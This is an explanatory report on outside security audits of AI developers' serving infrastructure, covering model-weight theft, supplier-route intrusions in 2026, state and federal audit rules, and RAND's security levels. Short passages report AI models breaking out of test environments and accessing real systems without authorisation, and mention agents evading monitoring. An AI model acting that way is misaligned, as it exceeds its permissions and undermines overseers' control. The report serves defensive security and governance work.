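# Third-party security auditing of AI developers' deployment infrastructure

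## What an infrastructure audit covers and what it protects

In a third-party security audit of an AI developer's deployment infrastructure, an outside person or firm, called the assessor, examines the systems through which the developer serves its models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models on servers that they own or rent. Customers and the companies' own staff send requests over a network and get text back. Deployment infrastructure means the machines, software, accounts, suppliers and procedures that make this exchange possible. The assessor tries to determine how well it would withstand someone who wanted to steal from it, tamper with it or use it without permission.

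Most outsiders who assess AI developers study how the models behave. They might ask a model for help with a cyberattack, for example, and record whether it refuses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would cover both model behaviour and infrastructure. It lists four risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An infrastructure audit covers information security and a good part of misuse, because many of the measures against misuse are programs running on the developer's servers. It covers little of the rest. A developer can do well in one kind of assessment and badly in the other, since a well-protected server can still hold a model that gives dangerous advice.

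### One request, from login to log file

A customer's program sends requests to a model through the developer's API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program calls another). Each request first reaches a gateway, which checks the customer's key, confirms that the account may use that model and caps requests per minute. A router then picks a group of machines with spare capacity. On many services, a safety filter screens the text before it goes further. This filter is often a smaller model trained to recognise requests for help with weapons or hacking.

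The request then goes to the inference server, whose processors hold the model weights (the numbers learned in training) and use them to compute the answer one word fragment at a time. A second filter may screen the answer before it reaches the customer. The service also logs who sent the request and when, and often the full text of the request and answer, for billing, for investigating abuse, or so the customer can return to the conversation later.

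The build system turns engineers' code into finished software and installs it on all of these machines. It is easy to overlook because customers never touch it, but it may be the most powerful part of the infrastructure. Anyone who controls it can switch off a filter or add a few lines that copy the logs elsewhere, and the change will look like an ordinary update.

Developers arrange these parts differently, but the table is a reasonable general outline. It also lists who, other than customers, typically has access.

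| Part | Who else can reach it | What an intruder gains there |
|---|---|---|
| Login and API gateway | Support staff; suppliers of sign-on software | Other people's accounts; use of restricted models |
| Request routing | Operations engineers; the cloud host | The power to interrupt traffic or steer it around the filters |
| Safety filters | Safety teams; contractors who test them | Knowledge of what the filters miss; the power to weaken them |
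| Inference servers | Infrastructure engineers; the cloud host; data-centre technicians | The weights; customers' requests while the machine processes them |
| Logs and stored data | Support, abuse and research staff; analytics suppliers | Conversations, files, account records |
| Build system | Software engineers; authors of outside code packages; AI coding agents | The power to alter every other part |

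A developer that offers a model commercially cannot keep the weights on a machine with no network connection, which would otherwise be the obvious way to protect them. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, says in its report on securing model weights that customers expect the model to be online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on security practices, which draws on what the industry body's member companies do, recommends encrypting weights in storage and data in transit. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but a server has to decrypt them to compute with them, so their security then depends heavily on who can get onto the server.

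Two facts make a frontier model's weights easier to protect. The files are large, running to terabytes according to RAND, so monitoring can catch a copy being taken out. Hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, so a developer can give staff and programs an interface that runs the model without exposing the weights.

### What there is to lose

The model weights are one of four assets that an infrastructure audit helps protect. The second is customer data, such as conversations, uploaded files and contact details, which may include a business customer's trade secrets. The third is the set of safeguards that restrict what people can do with the model, namely filters, account checks and usage limits. An intruder who disables these may do serious harm without stealing anything. The fourth is the availability of the service, which hospitals or banks may have come to rely on.

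RAND's report deals only with the first of these. It mentions the others, including the model's integrity and availability and the misuse of legitimate APIs, but reasonably leaves them out of scope. An assessor who uses only RAND's well-known scale of security levels, which rates developers by how capable an attacker they could stop from stealing the weights, can therefore assess the protection of only one of the four assets.

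Still, there is a good argument for putting the weights first, because nearly every safeguard the public hears about runs on the developer's machines. The login, the filters, the usage limits, the logs that help an investigator spot a suspicious customer, and the power to close that customer's account all operate between the customer and the model. Someone with a copy of the weights bypasses them all by running the model on their own hardware. The developer has also trained the model to refuse some requests, and a stolen copy retains that training, but a thief can undo much of it with a modest amount of further training.

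Stealing a model also spares the thief the cost of training it, which is far higher than the cost of running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These figures are from 2024 and the models have since been superseded, but the large gap remains. Besides computing power, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, the layout the weights fit into, which RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

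Nor can the developer take the weights back. After a password leak a company resets passwords; after a leak of weights it has no equivalent move, since it can't patch or switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Such leaks had happened even before RAND's 2024 report, which counts one for certain and perhaps a second among the leading models of their day. (Where a developer has chosen to publish a model's weights, none of this applies, and an audit of its servers is about the other three assets.)

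### Who might attack

Criminals mostly want something they can sell. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 71* describes a wave of attacks in 2026 on software that the AI industry depends on, in which hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's threat researchers attributed one of the largest attacks in the wave to hackers linked to North Korea, so criminals and states are not always distinct. States differ from criminals in having more patience and money. RAND observes that discussions of commercial companies' security often don't mention high-priority state operations, and argues that discussions of AI developers' security need to consider them because the models may matter to national security.

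Insiders, who include contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, are hard to defend against because they already have valid logins. The usual defense is a control (a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a security failure) that no one can satisfy alone. The Frontier Model Forum recommends requiring two or more administrators to act together on critical operations, which guards against honest mistakes as well as bribery.

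AI agents acting outside their permissions are the newest entry on the list, and recent incidents show that the risk is no longer speculative. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards for those tests, and a mistake in the setup of an outside evaluator's environment had left the models connected to the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Metz reported for Bloomberg in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*.

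The worrying case for an infrastructure audit is an AI agent inside the developer's own network. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary on how companies secure the models they use internally, treats these models as potential insiders because some have no safety training and some have access to the systems that train and deploy other models. An assessor who lists everyone with access to the build system should therefore include software agents and their permissions, as for staff.

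### Three intrusions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. A small group in a private online forum was using it the same day, according to a Bloomberg report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The group used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, a different supplier.

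Anthropic told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had detected no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The rest of the account comes from Bloomberg's source, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly did no hacking with the model, and nobody has claimed that it took the weights. Anthropic could in principle cut off the group's access, which it could not do to someone with a copy of the model. But limiting who could use Mythos was a central safeguard. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, describes the release programme as relying on secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls, and if Bloomberg's account is right, one of those environments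 failed on the first day.

The second case began on OpenAI's public discussion forum. Researchers at a startup called Hacktron found a flaw in the third-party software that runs the forum and, on July 25, combined it with a weakness in OpenAI's shared login to take over some employees' accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they used this access to reach the company's private code and submitted a harmless proposed change as proof. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it and paid them $6,500. It also confirmed the incident to the news agency AFP, according to Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri*. The forum gave the researchers a route to the company's code, even though a discussion forum would look like a very minor item on most lists of systems to audit.

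In October, press reports described a similar exercise against Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, researchers at Cathedral, another security startup, tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software without success. They then used AI agents, which got in through third-party business software in less than half a day. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports both companies' accounts. Cathedral claims to have seen salary data, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirms access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, along with contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners, but says Cathedral did not reach source code or weights. It also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accuses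 Cathedral of not disclosing everything it did.

In all three cases, the intruders got in through a supplier. An assessor who examined only the gateway, filters and inference servers would have missed all three. Three cases support only limited conclusions, though. In two of them, the intruders were researchers working under bug bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. These researchers look for easy ways in and publicise what they find, while a state that had copied a set of weights would keep quiet about it. Nobody is known to have reached the weights, but that depends on what the developers say and were able to detect.

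### Five kinds of assessment

People use "audit", "test" and "red teaming" loosely, so a developer can truthfully announce one kind of assessment while its customers assume it did another. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights can illustrate how these assessments differ.

In a controls audit, the assessor checks whether a control exists and whether staff followed it over the period. If the control is a rule that two people must approve each copy of the model weights, the assessor reads the rule, interviews the administrators and checks a sample of access records for both approvals. SOC 2, a common type of report on service companies, works roughly this way. Certification is a broader check of whether the organisation meets a published standard, such as ISO 27001 for information security management, and the result is only pass or fail. If the standard doesn't require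 two-person approval of weight copies, the certificate is no evidence that the organisation has that rule.

A penetration tester tries to get around the rule rather than reviewing the paperwork. They might forge the second approval or find a backup copy that the rule doesn't cover. The aim is to find out whether a skilled attacker can break into a defined system in the time allowed, and by what route. Finding a route proves that the system can be broken into. If the tester finds none in two weeks, that is weaker evidence that the system is secure, since a real attacker may have a year.

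A threat-led red team exercise imitates a particular kind of attacker on live systems, usually without warning most of the defenders. The assessor might play a bribed engineer who holds one valid approval and needs another, to test whether anyone would notice soon enough to stop the attack. In the OpenAI case, Hacktron proposed a change to the company's code. In most companies, a second engineer must approve such a change before the build system installs it. A red team exercise could show whether a reviewer would have caught a malicious change, which a bounty report can't. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had brought in Cathedral, the firm that got into Anthropic, to attack its defences alongside OpenAI's own staff.

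Evaluating a model's behaviour shows how it responds to prompts, but not who can copy its weights. AI companies also use "red teaming" to describe evaluations that try to provoke bad answers, so "external red teaming" in a company's announcement may mean that no outsider examined its servers. Brundage and colleagues warn that even rigorous evaluations of a model in isolation can't establish whether the company around it is safe and secure. They propose that auditors state how much confidence each conclusion deserves, on a scale they call AI Assurance Levels.

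Behavioural evaluation and infrastructure auditing overlap at the safety filters. A behavioural evaluator sends a thousand dangerous requests and counts how many the filter stops. An infrastructure assessor checks whether every request passes through the filter, including those from staff tools and partners' environments, and who can turn it off. A filter that stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests in the evaluator's test gives no protection on a route that bypasses it.

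## Who requires an outside audit, and what each rule asks for

No American law written for frontier AI (the most capable models of their day) yet requires developers to let an outsider check their systems. An Illinois statute will be the first, starting in 2028. California and New York have similar laws that don't require an audit, a federal bill is in committee, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Of the four assets an infrastructure audit covers, most of these texts name only the model weights.

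| Rule | Who it covers | From when | Outside assessor | Infrastructure security | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2028 | Compulsory, every year | "Unreleased model weights" only | A summary and a redacted audit report |
| California SB 53 | The same | January 2026 | Optional | The same clause | The developer's own framework and model reports |
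| New York RAISE Act | The same revenue threshold | January 2027 | Optional | Follows California's template | The developer's own disclosures |
| California SB 813 | Assessors who want state approval | State criteria due by January 2028 | Optional | No mention | The state's criteria for approval |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | August 2025 | One of several listed security measures | Yes, in some detail | Summaries, where they help manage risk |
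| White House accord | Six companies | Signed September 2026 | Promised | Only indirectly | Left to each company |

### Illinois

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It follows the same template as the California and New York laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main addition is an annual independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call a significant step beyond the other two states in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies must be audited if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and their corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

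Such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Each year the auditor checks whether the company has complied with this part of the act, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

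So the auditor mostly tests the company against its own promises. The Illinois General Assembly set no minimum level of security, so a company could pass by following a modest framework. Publishing the framework offers some protection, because customers and rivals can see how little it commits the company to. But if the framework describes "cybersecurity practices" in very general terms, an auditor would have trouble finding a violation.

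The act also doesn't define "unreleased". The word could mean weights that the developer has never published, which would cover nearly every commercial model on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers. It could also mean only the weights of models that the developer hasn't yet launched. The act's requirement that developers publish a model's "release date", apparently the day customers first get access, supports this narrower reading. But the clause would then stop covering the weights on the inference servers on the day the model went on sale. The broader reading fits the clause's purpose better, because a thief gains just as much from stealing a model after launch. A developer that wants a useful audit can avoid the ambiguity by covering both kinds of weights in its framework.

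The other three assets get less attention. Safety filters are probably covered by a different item on the list, the one on how the company applies mitigations against catastrophic risk. Customer data and service availability have no item of their own, and the auditor has little reason to look at them unless a failure could lead to a catastrophe.

The act lets the company choose its auditor, but the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have shown that it is competent, and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Safety expertise is a slightly odd requirement for auditing security, since someone who can measure whether a model will help with a bioweapon may never have examined a build system. The act doesn't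 require a security specialist.

The auditor gets access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. "Materials" most naturally means documents and records, and the act does not give the auditor a right to attack a live system. The audit will therefore probably be a controls audit, with penetration testing only if the company agrees.

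The report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and describe the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company may redact what it needs to in order to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The infrastructure section will probably be the most heavily redacted, because security findings fit these grounds for redaction better than almost anything else in the report.

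A company that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The public embarrassment of having no report to show may well deter companies more than the fine.

Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, but theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. California's law defines the term the same way and allows 15 days. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's weights, the company would therefore have no duty under these clauses to tell either state until someone was hurt or killed. The Illinois auditor might still discover the theft, since the developer's framework must cover the security of at least some weights, but the audit might take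 place many months later.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) contains the clause on unreleased weights that Illinois later copied. It also requires each large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. For each new model, the developer must summarise how much outside evaluators were involved, though it can comply with both requirements by explaining that it uses outsiders very little.

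Still, SB 53 gives some legal force to companies' voluntary promises. A large developer must "implement" and "comply with" its published framework, and may not make materially false statements about doing so. If a developer promises in its framework to have an outside firm review its security every year, it breaks the law by skipping the review. It can remove the promise, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Making such promises enforceable may also discourage companies from making them.

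New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the act gives a new state office the power to make rules. The bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors and report annually to the attorney general, but the final version dropped that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's law also lacks the requirement, although the state's working group on AI policy had recommended third-party audits.

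California addressed the subject again in September 2026 with SB 813, which creates a category of state-approved assessors called independent verification organisations. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set application requirements and criteria for approving them, including technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presents it as the first framework of its kind in the nation.

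The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that developers don't have to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to operate in California. But an audit may help a developer in court. If someone sues a developer over harm that its model caused, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. Developers that expect to do well therefore have a reason to pay for an audit. The law's criteria concern how assessors judge "the risks posed by an AI system or model". The agency and its working groups have yet to choose the standards that will determine whether this includes the machines around the model.

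### Europe and the US Congress

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers infrastructure in more detail than any of the state laws. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to protect the models and the hardware they run on, and to specify which kinds of attacker, including insiders, their defences are meant to stop. This gives an outside assessor a definite standard to test against, which the Illinois audit may lack. The Code's security appendix includes outside reviews alongside measures such as red teaming and bug bounties. Companies send full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish only summaries, where these help to manage the risk.

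In the US Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Obernolte's office says the bill would impose duties that rise with the size of the developer, including independent audits and incident reporting, and would set a single national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill had not left its House committees by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it passed in that form, it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before the first report appeared. If the Illinois law stays in force, it lets a developer comply by following a federal rule instead, as long as that rule requires audits at least as strict.

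Congress has already enacted a narrower provision in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. It directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. Developers would have to meet these requirements to get military contracts, but the requirements would not apply to companies that don't sell to the department.

### The White House accord

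On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
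- A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The board committee is a useful addition. An assessor who reports only to the head of security reports to the person with the most to lose from a bad result, and a committee of independent directors could insist on repairs that managers would rather delay.

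The accord's cybersecurity provisions, however, mainly concern what the models might do to others. The controls should cover risks "involving cybersecurity", and companies should prevent their models from breaking into technical systems. This focus is understandable after a summer in which several developers' models did so. It overlaps with infrastructure security where the same measures keep an AI agent inside its test environment and away from the build system. But the accord contains no explicit instruction for the auditor to check whether a criminal or a foreign state could break in from outside and steal the weights.

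The accord leaves most practical questions to the companies. Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, and neither that account nor Mascellino's mentions a deadline for the first audit or a duty to publish the result. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. When nobody has a duty to publish, what the public learns depends largely on the assessor's contract. For example, when METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post describing the results.

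The phrase "auditor or evaluator" may be the most important in the document, because it lets a company keep its promise by hiring people who study how models behave, without having anyone look at its servers.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI's first agreements under the accord follow that pattern. In November 2026 the company announced that four organisations would work with its internal models and systems, and it linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will do. The agreements came in the same week that California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in about 80 incidents.

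Apollo Research will study selected models, some of them unreleased, to see whether they might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model improves by trial and error. One will cover alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) and the other monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

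All five pieces of work concern alignment or monitoring rather than infrastructure security. None of the four assessors is assigned to check who can copy the weights, whether a supplier's login could be used to reach customer data, or whether an engineer can switch off a filter alone. Their access is still deep. OpenAI has said that assessors may see model checkpoints (saved copies of a model from during its training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Someone studying the monitoring could well discover that an AI agent can evade it, which is an infrastructure problem if that agent has access to the company's network. OpenAI's separate arrangement with the startup Cathedral focuses on the company's defences.

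The emphasis on behaviour began earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models, and the company's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also deals with these evaluations.

Companies have also made promises about infrastructure, usually in the details of their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework listed regular checks of security controls by third-party auditors among the measures for its more dangerous models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy as of May 2025, Anthropic expected independent testing by expert red teams for models that needed its stricter security standard. Google's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework tied its recommended protection to RAND's security levels. Companies revise these documents often, so an assessor should work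 from the version in force when the audit begins.

### RAND's four options

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compares mandatory audits, purchasing conditions and voluntary promises as ways to get companies to adopt security standards. It draws on seven American schemes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It concludes that a working scheme needs a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security.

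They then sketched three schemes for AI. In the most demanding, Congress would pass a law and a new institute in the Commerce Department would enforce security standards on every developer of high-risk models. The standards would include protection against attacks by foreign governments. Developers would register their models and submit a security plan. Inspectors would visit, and a government team would run its own penetration tests. The institute could impose rising penalties and, as a last resort, suspend a company's operations.

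Under a milder scheme, a developer would need authorisation to sell to federal agencies, through an extension of the existing programme for approving cloud services. An outside assessor would audit the developer periodically, regular scans would check for known vulnerabilities, and a developer that fell short could lose its authorisation.

The industry could also run its own certification scheme, with outside audits and a public register from which certified companies could be removed. Joining would be voluntary, but companies that joined would have to follow the rules.

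RAND's remaining option is self-regulation with government support. The government would share intelligence about attackers, help write standards, and give developers access to its penetration testing and staff vetting. Nobody would check whether a company used any of this support. Mitch and colleagues rated the four options as follows.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in keeping the burden on industry low |
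|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The researchers drew on other industries to make these judgements, and no AI scheme exists yet to test them against. The top rating for government enforcement seems right in principle, since it is the only option that covers every high-risk developer, willing or not. But the rating assumes that the new institute could hire people able to break into a frontier developer's network, who are scarce and expensive. Mitch and colleagues see one advantage in industry certification, since companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped to write them.

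The White House accord is closest to self-regulation, with a promise of outside audit added. The defence provision resembles authorisation for federal use, but only for one department. The Illinois law is harder to classify. It has three of RAND's four elements in some form: a state agency to receive the reports, a compulsory audit and an attorney general who can seek fines. It lacks the fourth, security requirements. The law does require developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, and a company that named a standard there, with the level it intended to reach, would give its auditor something definite to measure against.

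## Setting the scope and the standard

The Illinois auditor will test each company against its own published framework, so the audit depends heavily on how the company words its promises. No assessor could show that a company had broken the promise "Our model weights are secure," because it doesn't specify which weights or which attackers it covers. A developer that lost one copy could reply that it had meant the others. The developer and the assessor need to replace this promise with a claim that a finding could contradict, and they should do so before testing starts, while neither side knows the results.

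### From a promise to a claim that can fail

Larkfield is an invented developer that rents cloud servers and sells access to one large model, Heron. Larkfield probably has dozens of copies of Heron's weights: one on each group of inference servers, plus backups, training checkpoints and versions fine-tuned for particular customers. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers get around a company's main defences. A thief needs only one such copy, however well the company protects the rest. The audit's scope should therefore include every place that stores or loads the weights. A scope based on the systems the security team already looks after would miss forgotten copies, which are probably the easiest to steal.

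Larkfield also has to say which attackers it expects to keep out, since almost any company is secure against some attackers. It chooses a person with one valid login, who could be a dishonest engineer or a criminal with a contractor's stolen password. The assessor then knows where to begin an attempted theft and how much help to assume the attacker has.

Larkfield can base its list of systems on the five environments in which RAND thinks developers need to protect a model. These are training, research on large trained models, internal deployment for the developer's staff, the public API, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model. Larkfield believes it has no on-premises deployments, and it should write that down too, because the assessor can check it against transfer records.

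The scope needs dates because some kinds of evidence cover a longer period than others. Approval records can cover six months, but an attempted break-in shows only what was possible in the week it took place. The assessor would need the history of the system's settings to judge whether the same was possible earlier.

The two sides should also agree on what counts as evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes auditing guidelines for companies that provide models. Under the heading of audit policy, the auditor first confirms that policies for model assurance exist and are under version control. That is a sensible place to start, but a company could pass that check on the day an engineer copied the weights to a laptop. Larkfield's scope statement asks for more:

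> This audit tests the claim that, from 1 January to 30 June 2027, nobody using a single employee's or contractor's login could copy Heron's weights out of Larkfield's control without a second person's approval. The claim applies to every complete copy of the weights, including backups, training checkpoints and fine-tuned versions. It assumes an attacker with one valid login and 30 days to use it, but no accomplice and no software flaw unknown to its maker. The audit covers the training and research clusters, the staff assistant, the public API, the build system, and Larkfield's administrator accounts at its cloud host. It does not cover customer data, safety filters or availability. Larkfield states that no customer or partner holds a copy, and the assessor will check this. The assessor will also examine every recorded copy of the weights made in the period and compare system settings on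 three dates of the assessor's choosing. In May, the assessor will use four different logins to try to steal a dummy file as large as the weights. The claim fails if any copy of the weights left without two approvals or if any attempt gets the dummy file out. Where logs are missing, the assessor will report no conclusion for that system. The assessor will not examine the cloud host's staff or buildings, and the report will state this next to its conclusion.

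A single unapproved copy would refute this claim. The claim is still fairly modest, because the imagined attacker works alone and knows of no undisclosed software flaws. A pass wouldn't show that Larkfield can keep out an organised criminal group, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report gives developers shared terms for describing attackers. It sorts hacking operations into five groups by resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 should also have every control from SL1 and SL2. The table lists a few of the controls each level adds.

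| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort, or with no particular target | Weights kept on servers and never on staff devices; compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive actions; a top outside red team that sees designs and code |
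| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which keeps data protected from the rest of the machine during processing; regular attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use; supervised access for everyone; mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed |

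The gap between SL2 and SL3 probably matters most to an assessor. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could fully meet SL2 and still have many engineers who could each steal the weights.

At SL4, developers build the most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on ordinary software. One such protection is a limit on outgoing data, which gives the assessor a number to check. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 231 days to get them all out through that connection, or 23 days at a megabyte a second. Keeping the limit low is difficult because a popular service has to send out a great deal of text. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while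 others thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

An assessor should distinguish between whether a developer has the controls on RAND's list for a level and whether it would keep out the attackers that level describes. RAND compiled its lists with the help of 32 interviews and offers them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An assessor who found every SL4 control in place could report that with confidence, but would have much weaker grounds for saying that the developer could keep out a state hacking group.

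The levels also can't be averaged across areas. A developer with SL4 software security and SL2 staff vetting has not reached SL3, because even excellent software security doesn't stop a bribed administrator.

### Whether anyone can audit against the upper levels

SL3 now has something close to an assessable standard. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls against 31 ways of stealing weights. The researchers adapted them from SP 800-53, the large catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. They designed the set so that a developer could introduce it in stages within six to 12 months. NIST also publishes procedures for assessing the controls in its catalogue, so an assessor would have existing tests to start from. For SL4, the list in the 2024 report still seems to be the main guide.

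The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together AI developers, data-centre companies and security specialists, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the first draft of the standard in March, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and adds its requirements to the NIST catalogue.

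Some of these requirements are precise enough for a developer to fail. For example, every network link between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected systems. But the draft leaves many other values to the developer. It requires tests of whether data can leak out but doesn't set their frequency, and it lets each developer choose its own limit on outgoing data. Two developers could follow the draft and end up with quite different protection, so an assessor would need a scope statement that sets the missing values. The draft also makes the developer's own chief security officer or site manager responsible for approving the secure facilities, which is strange for a third-party audit.

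Commercial services face a more basic obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues describe a network with no connection to the outside world and no publicly accessible parts, so the servers behind a public API can't be on it. The design suits a developer that uses its best models internally to automate AI research, which is the main use the Task Force has in mind.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses deployment more directly. It describes SL5 facilities for running trained models and argues that developers can build them now with proven technology, whereas the 2024 report considered SL5 out of reach. These data centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would not suit a chatbot with millions of users. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An assessor could therefore use the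 SL3 controls for a commercial API today, but has no finished standard for assessing a commercial API at SL5.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP

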